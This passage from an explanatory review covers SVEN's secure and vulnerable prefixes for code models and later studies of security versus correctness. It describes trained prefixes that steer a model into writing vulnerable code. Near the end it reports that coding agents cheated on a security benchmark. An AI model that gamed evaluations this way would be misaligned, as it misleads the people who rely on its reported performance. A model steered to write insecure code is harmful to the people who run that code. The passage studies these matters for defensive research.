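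In the preprint's results for the 2.7B model, the original model's security rate fluctuated between variants, as Copilot's had. With the secure prefix, the rate was 100% on all of them, even after the unsafe example. The vulnerable prefix kept the rate low, with a partial exception on the prompt with the famous programmer's name. There, the model often misplaced a parenthesis, so the program never inserted the email address into the database command. The code did not work, but it counted as secure because an attacker could not exploit it.

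This is good evidence of stability for one task, but that task favours SVEN. SQL injection has more training examples than any other weakness, and the secure prefix already scored 100% on both of its main scenarios. The preprint also includes two prompts that each allow two flaws, such as path traversal and cross-site scripting. All programs generated with the secure prefix were free of both flaws, compared with fewer than 15% of those generated with the vulnerable prefix.

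A relevant example of secure code in the prompt can partly counteract the vulnerable prefix's effect. When Zhang and colleagues added a secure function from their library, the security rate rose from 37.2% to 42.7% for the attacked 2.7B model and from 35.0% to 44.9% for the attacked 350M model. Both rates remained well below those of CodeGen without a prefix.

He and Vechev also trained prefixes for InCoder, with 6.7 billion parameters, and SantaCoder, with 1.3 billion. The prefixes again made the generated code safer or less safe, depending on which one was used. He and Vechev left three C weaknesses (null pointer dereference, use after free and integer overflow) out of these tests because the two models had too little training in C and C++. SVEN had mixed results on those weaknesses with CodeGen, so the two models' overall rates are not directly comparable with CodeGen's.

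The effect on correctness varied by model. With the secure prefix, InCoder's pass@1 rose from 15.7 to 16.8, while SantaCoder's fell from 13.8 to 13.2. The drop in first-attempt accuracy seen in CodeGen therefore did not occur in every model. The vulnerable prefix hurt SantaCoder more, lowering its pass@100 from 38.5 to 34.2.

### Weaknesses outside the training data

SVEN covers only nine of the many catalogued weaknesses, so its practical value depends partly on what its prefixes do when code is at risk of the others. He and Vechev ran two tests of this with CodeGen 2.7B at temperature 0.4. The table compares the results with those of the main experiments.

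| Test | Scenarios | No prefix | Secure prefix | Vulnerable prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 trained weaknesses | 18 | 59.1% | 92.3% | 36.8% |
| 4 untrained weaknesses | 12 | 53.4% | 77.1% | 44.7% |
| 13 other untrained weaknesses | 17 | 49.1% | 57.3% | 44.8% |

The gain of 23.7 points on the first four untrained weaknesses is impressive, but some of those weaknesses resemble the training data. One is CWE-119, a general category of memory errors that includes the out-of-bounds reads and writes SVEN was trained on. Another is unsafe deserialization, in which loading untrusted data can run an attacker's code. With the secure prefix, the model used `yaml.safe_load` instead of `yaml.load`. The training data didn't contain `safe_load`, but it did contain other functions whose names begin with `safe_`, and He and Vechev think this is probably why the prefix worked.

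The results for hard-coded credentials, where a program contains its own password, are harder to explain by similar names. They also show that a program can pass a security check and still be insecure. In the preprint's example of an improvement, the program computes an MD5 hash of the user's name and password and grants access if the result differs from a fixed five-character string. An MD5 hash written in the usual way has 32 characters, so the two always differ and every password meets the condition for access. The conference version has a better example, in which the program reads the correct password from a configuration file.

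The 13 other weaknesses are more varied and include weak encryption, unsafe temporary files and passwords stored in cookies. On these, the secure prefix gained only 8.2 points, about a quarter of its gain on the trained weaknesses. He and Vechev attribute the failures to a lack of relevant examples in the training data.

Zhang and colleagues ran a stricter test by training a new secure prefix on data without any of the nine tested weaknesses. SecCoder's security rate averaged 7.2 points higher than this prefix's. But the comparison favours SecCoder, because its library contained secure examples for the tested weaknesses. The new prefix also learned from 723 randomly chosen pairs in a C and C++ collection, although many of the test scenarios were in Python.

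He and Vechev write that the secure prefix does not make the model less secure on the untrained weaknesses where it fails to generalise. This is true on average, but the prefix lowered the security rate by 19.9 points in one of their scenarios, "CWE-732 1-c", where the model has to save a file so that only certain users can access it.

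## What later studies found and how the work was received

The conference paper won one of the 17 Distinguished Paper Awards at CCS 2023, according to ACM SIGSAC's *ACM CCS The Best Paper Awards*. As they had promised in the preprint, He and Vechev released the code, the datasets and the trained prefixes, both secure and vulnerable, in a public repository, *SVEN*. This made SVEN easy to rerun, and it became a common baseline for new secure code generation methods.

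The release also let other researchers check how many of the secure programs worked. He and Vechev could not measure this because they tested security on one set of prompts and correctness on another, HumanEval.

### Testing security and correctness together

In *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024) found two faults in the security rate. It counts duplicate suggestions only once, which can make a model's suggestions look safer than they are, and it ignores whether a program does its job. In one case, given a function for pinging a web address to complete, CodeGen with the secure prefix wrote only comments, which contain no vulnerabilities.

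Fu and colleagues built a benchmark, CodeGuard+, that tests the same programs for both correctness and security. Its 91 prompts, in Python and C/C++, cover 34 CWEs, and 31 of them come from Pearce and colleagues' Copilot study. Fu and colleagues wrote unit tests for every prompt and often had to make the task more specific first. For example, one prompt asked for a function to "unsubscribe" an email address, so they added that this meant deleting it from the database. A program counted as secure only if neither CodeQL nor Sonar, another static analyser, found a flaw.

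Their main measure, secure-pass@k, uses the same formula as pass@k, but a program counts as a success only if it passes both the unit tests and the security check. Secure-pass@1 is the chance that a single generated program passes both. If five of ten programs work, six are secure and three are both, secure-pass@1 is 0.3.

Fu and colleagues tested CodeGen 2.7B with and without He and Vechev's secure prefix. They used ordinary sampling, as He and Vechev had, and beam sampling, which extends several partial programs in parallel and keeps the likelier ones. The last two rows of the table show results for constrained decoding, Fu and colleagues' own method.

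| Model | Token selection | pass@1 | secure-pass@1 | Security rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen | ordinary | 49.89% | 26.07% | 53.65% |
| CodeGen with SVEN | ordinary | 42.95% | 29.14% | 71.91% |
| CodeGen | beam | 61.35% | 33.77% | 54.08% |
| CodeGen with SVEN | beam | 55.24% | 36.30% | 67.42% |
| CodeGen | constrained | 61.05% | 51.25% | 79.12% |
| CodeGen with SVEN | constrained | 54.20% | 46.26% | 79.38% |

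With ordinary sampling, SVEN raised the security rate by 18 points but secure-pass@1 by only 3. With the prefix, the share of working programs that were secure rose from 41% to 52%, but fewer programs worked. The drop in pass@1, about 14% in relative terms, cancelled most of the gain and was close to the same model's drop on HumanEval. Switching CodeGen to beam sampling, with no security training, improved secure-pass@1 more than twice as much as the prefix did.

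A completion of the "unsubscribe" prompt shows how a program can be secure and useless. The function had to check whether an address was in the `users` table and delete it. With the secure prefix, the model wrote

```
cursor.execute("SELECT?", (email,))
```

This code passes the address separately from the command, which is the right defence against SQL injection, but the command names no table and deletes nothing. On this prompt, SVEN's secure-pass@1 was 74 points lower than CodeGen's, even though SQL injection is the weakness with the most training examples.

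The benchmark is a harder test for SVEN than He and Vechev's own, because 58 of its 91 prompts concern weaknesses outside SVEN's training data. But the same problem appeared on 11 of the 33 prompts about weaknesses it was trained on, where SVEN had a lower secure-pass@1 than CodeGen despite an equal or higher security rate. One of the 11 was the web page that greets a visitor by name. SVEN's security rate there was 100% and its secure-pass@1 was 4%, while CodeGen's were 22.8% and 18%. The unit test for that page looks for an HTML tag as well as the greeting, so some of the failures may have been harmless replies in plain text.

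### Constrained decoding

Fu and colleagues proposed controlling how the software selects tokens, without changing the model. For each prompt, someone first writes constraints, which are phrases the program must or must not contain. A constraint might require a check that an array index is within range, or require `snprintf`, which limits how much text it writes to memory, instead of the riskier `sprintf`. While generating code, the software steers some of its partial programs towards the required phrases and avoids tokens that could lead to forbidden ones.

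Constraints raised CodeGen's secure-pass@1 to 51%, well above SVEN's best score without them. Adding the secure prefix lowered it to 46%, probably because the prefix had already reduced the number of working programs. StarCoder2, an open model with 3 billion parameters, reached 60% with constraints, compared with 47% for GPT-4 without them.

The comparison with SVEN is uneven because the constraints contain part of the solution. Whoever writes them must already know which weakness threatens the program and which function or check prevents it. Fu and colleagues say an undergraduate security course is enough preparation, but an autocomplete tool cannot ask its user for a new constraint every few lines. SVEN, by contrast, uses the same prefix for every prompt. The constrained decoding software also generated up to 100 programs per prompt to find ten that met the constraints, and the scores exclude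 the rejected programs. Constrained decoding looks most useful where an organisation has a few known rules to enforce.

### SafeCoder

*Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) describes He and Vechev's next method, SafeCoder, which mixes examples of secure and vulnerable code into instruction tuning. In this stage, a pretrained model learns from examples of requests and good answers. SVEN was designed for models that complete code, but many programmers now put requests in plain language to chat models, which developers create through instruction tuning.

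SafeCoder keeps SVEN's idea of concentrating on the changed tokens. On secure programs it uses the usual language modelling loss, and on vulnerable programs it uses an "unlikelihood" loss,

$$-\sum_{t} m_t \log\big(1 - P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, i)\big)$$

where $i$ is the instruction and $m_t$ is the mask value, as in SVEN's losses. If the model gives a vulnerable token a probability of 0.6, the loss is 0.92, and at 0.1 it is only 0.11. This takes the place of SVEN's contrastive loss, which needs a vulnerable prefix for comparison. SafeCoder produces a single, safer model, so it has no switch for generating vulnerable code.

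SVEN and SafeCoder also preserve correctness differently. SVEN's KL loss keeps the model close to its original predictions, which preserves correctness only indirectly. SafeCoder trains on ordinary requests and good answers in the same run as its security training. He and colleagues compared SafeCoder with an adaptation of SVEN's training on the same data, varying the weight of the KL loss from 0.2 to 25.6. The adapted SVEN gained correctness only by losing security, and vice versa, while SafeCoder scored well on both.

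They also replaced the manual selection of training data with an automatic search:

1. Keywords and limits on the size of a change reduced 145 million GitHub commits to about 150,000.
2. CodeQL managed to analyse the code before and after about 25,000 of these.
3. In 1,211 cases, CodeQL found a weakness before the commit and none of that type afterwards.
4. Rebalancing and cleaning left 465 examples covering 23 CWEs and six languages.

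Jingxuan He and colleagues combined these with SVEN's 803 pairs. On 60 scenarios, six models trained on the combined data wrote secure code about 90% of the time, compared with 59% to 70% after ordinary instruction tuning. StarCoder-1B reached 92% with the combined data but 74% with SVEN's pairs alone, so the wider coverage made a large difference.

SafeCoder lowered HumanEval pass@1 for all six models, by 0.9 to 2.7 points, a small loss of usefulness that He and colleagues describe as negligible. They still measured security and correctness on separate programs. They also used CodeQL both to select the new training examples and to score the results, so some of the improvement may consist of code that suits CodeQL's queries. On weaknesses missing from the training data, SafeCoder made little difference to three of four models and improved the fourth by about 10 points.

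Jingxuan He and colleagues note that SafeCoder does not handle code-completion models or repair a chat model that has already been instruction-tuned. SVEN's approach of adding security to a finished model still applies in those cases.

### Larger tests on other models

In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) tested SVEN, SafeCoder, constrained decoding and PromSec, which keeps revising a prompt until an analyser finds no flaws in the resulting code. They used more than 2,300 Python tasks from two datasets, BigCodeBench and an extended version of SecCodePLT. They counted a program as secure only if the analysers CodeQL, Bearer and Bandit all found no flaws in it.

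On BigCodeBench, every method except constrained decoding substantially lowered the share of programs that were both secure and correct. Constrained decoding raised that share for two models and lowered it for two others, even though Dai and colleagues chose its constraints after seeing which flaws each model tended to produce. On the other dataset, hardly any method improved on the original models.

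For SVEN, they took programs that were secure and working before its use and counted how many became secure but broken.

| Model | BigCodeBench | Extended SecCodePLT |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 69% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 34% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 59% | 37% |
| Mistral-7B | 72% | 67% |
| StarCoder-1B | 68% | 21% |

These losses are far larger than the fall in pass@1 on CodeGen. The table leaves out any programs that started to work, which makes SVEN look worse than a net figure would. Dai and colleagues list SVEN among the methods that change a model's weights, so they apparently tested an adaptation rather than the original prefixes. The results are therefore better evidence about SVEN's training method on newer models than about the prefixes He and Vechev released.

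Dai and colleagues then looked at how DeepSeek-Coder's programs had become secure. In 69 cases, SVEN had turned a working but insecure program into a secure one that did not work. About 75% of these were missing the code that had contained the flaw, and another 9% were meaningless text, such as one word repeated.

The study also casts doubt on using CodeQL alone to detect vulnerabilities. Dai and colleagues report that it can miss more than 20% of the vulnerabilities in generated code, and their small manual check suggests that it can miss a much larger share. Among the programs that Mistral wrote with SVEN, they confirmed 21 as vulnerable. CodeQL had found two of these, Bandit three and Bearer nine. Two language models used as judges caught nearly all 21 but also flagged most of the safe programs.

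Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a flaw. Dai and colleagues' main example of a missed vulnerability is a function that runs a script chosen by the user, which is what the task asked for. They also reproduced the published CodeQL results on the original test prompts. He and Vechev used CodeQL to check the code generated from each of those prompts for one expected weakness, which is easier than searching for any flaw in an open-ended program.

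Melissa Tessa and colleagues reported an even lower joint score in their January 2026 audit, *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*. They used the released CodeGen prefixes on 67 Python tasks, with ten attempts at each, and unit tests that checked both security and correct behaviour. CodeQL rated 66.3% of the 670 expected programs secure, but only 5.8% passed the unit tests. Another 46.0% did not run correctly, and the model produced no program in about a fifth of the attempts.

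The 5.8% does not show whether SVEN's prefix made CodeGen, an old and small model, better or worse. Tessa and colleagues report results for CodeGen without a prefix only on HumanEval, where it already did poorly, and not on these 67 tasks.

The audit also gives a "consensus" score of 7.0%, supposedly the share of programs that passed CodeQL, Bandit, a GPT-4o review and the unit tests. That cannot be right, because the share passing all four checks cannot exceed the share passing the unit tests. The 7.0% is identical to GPT-4o's own score, so 5.8% is the safer figure to use. Tessa and colleagues also found that rewording the comments in a prompt could make the secure prefix less effective.

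### The dataset's second life

Later studies found more problems with SVEN's reported security rate than with its training data. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, examined 50 vulnerable functions from that data and judged 94% of the labels correct. The figures for other earlier datasets ranged from 24% to 60%. Big-Vul and CrossVul, two of the collections from which He and Vechev had selected their examples, scored 25% and 48%. Yanjun Fu, who led the CodeGuard+ study, also worked on this one.

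The check was small and covered only functions labelled vulnerable. Ding and colleagues also used a majority vote of three reviewers for the other datasets they examined by hand, but not for SVEN's. Still, the gap is far too wide to be due to chance, and it supports He and Vechev's decision to inspect commits manually. That decision also kept the dataset small. Ding and colleagues consider its 1,606 functions and nine CWEs too few to train a good vulnerability detector, and built a larger dataset, PrimeVul, with automatic labels of similar accuracy.

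Other researchers have since used SVEN's pairs to test vulnerability detectors, though He and Vechev had contrasted detection with their own task. *VulAgent* (2025) uses them to evaluate a group of AI agents that form and check hypotheses about possible flaws. *SecCodePRM* (2026) uses them to test whether models can spot a vulnerability in an incomplete program, which could help a model correct itself as it writes. A specialised model with 7 billion parameters did best on this task, ahead of much larger general models.

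### Secure, working code from newer models

He and Vechev also helped to create a benchmark that uses neither separate test sets nor static analysers. In *BaxBench* (2025), Vero, Mündler and colleagues ask a model to write the complete backend (the server-side code) of a web application. The 392 tasks combine 28 applications with 14 programming frameworks. The researchers run functional tests on each program, then attack it with real exploits. A successful exploit is much stronger evidence of a flaw than an analyser's warning, but a program that survives may still have flaws that the exploits do not target.

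In early 2025, the best model wrote correct and secure programs for 35% of the tasks. More recent results are better. In a test from *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (October 2026), a model built the 28 applications in one Python framework without any security reminder. 26 of them worked, and 17 (61% of the 28) were also secure. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the later test covers only one of the 14 frameworks. Nine of the 11 failures were working programs with an exploitable flaw, which a test of function alone would miss.

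Plain text in the prompt now has a clear effect on security. He and Vechev had found that a comment asking CodeGen for secure code had no effect. When the prompt included reminders written to match the benchmark's exploits, 27 applications worked and 23 of those were also secure. These reminders contained much more information than the comment, and a real user would not know the exploits in advance, so 23 is close to an upper limit for prompting. A more realistic system, which looked up relevant security requirements for each task, produced 18 correct and secure applications but reduced the number that worked to 21.

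Other recent methods face the same trade-off. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) describes a method that identifies the likely risks of a task and then guides the model accordingly. The method improved the overall balance on BaxBench but produced modestly fewer working programs. SVEN is becoming less common as a baseline. For example, *MACGen* (2026), which presents a system of cooperating AI agents, uses plain prompting and four newer methods as its baselines.

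A model can score low on BaxBench for reasons other than poor security. *SecPI* (2026) found that the reasoning models it aimed to improve did very badly on BaxBench, perhaps because the benchmark's format is unusual. The researchers had to train the models on 6,776 tasks in the same style before they could measure any effect of security training.

The gap between working and secure code is wider for coding agents, which edit files and run commands in an existing project. In April 2026, the best result in Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* came from the Cursor coding tool with GPT-5.5, which produced working code in 84.9% of tasks but secure code in only 24.0%. Endor Labs, which sells security software, later reported in *Recall, not reasoning* that scoring errors and cheating by agents had inflated some scores, though the gap remained after it corrected them. Anthropic's Claude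 Fable 5.1 led on both measures in a later round, described in the company's *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*.
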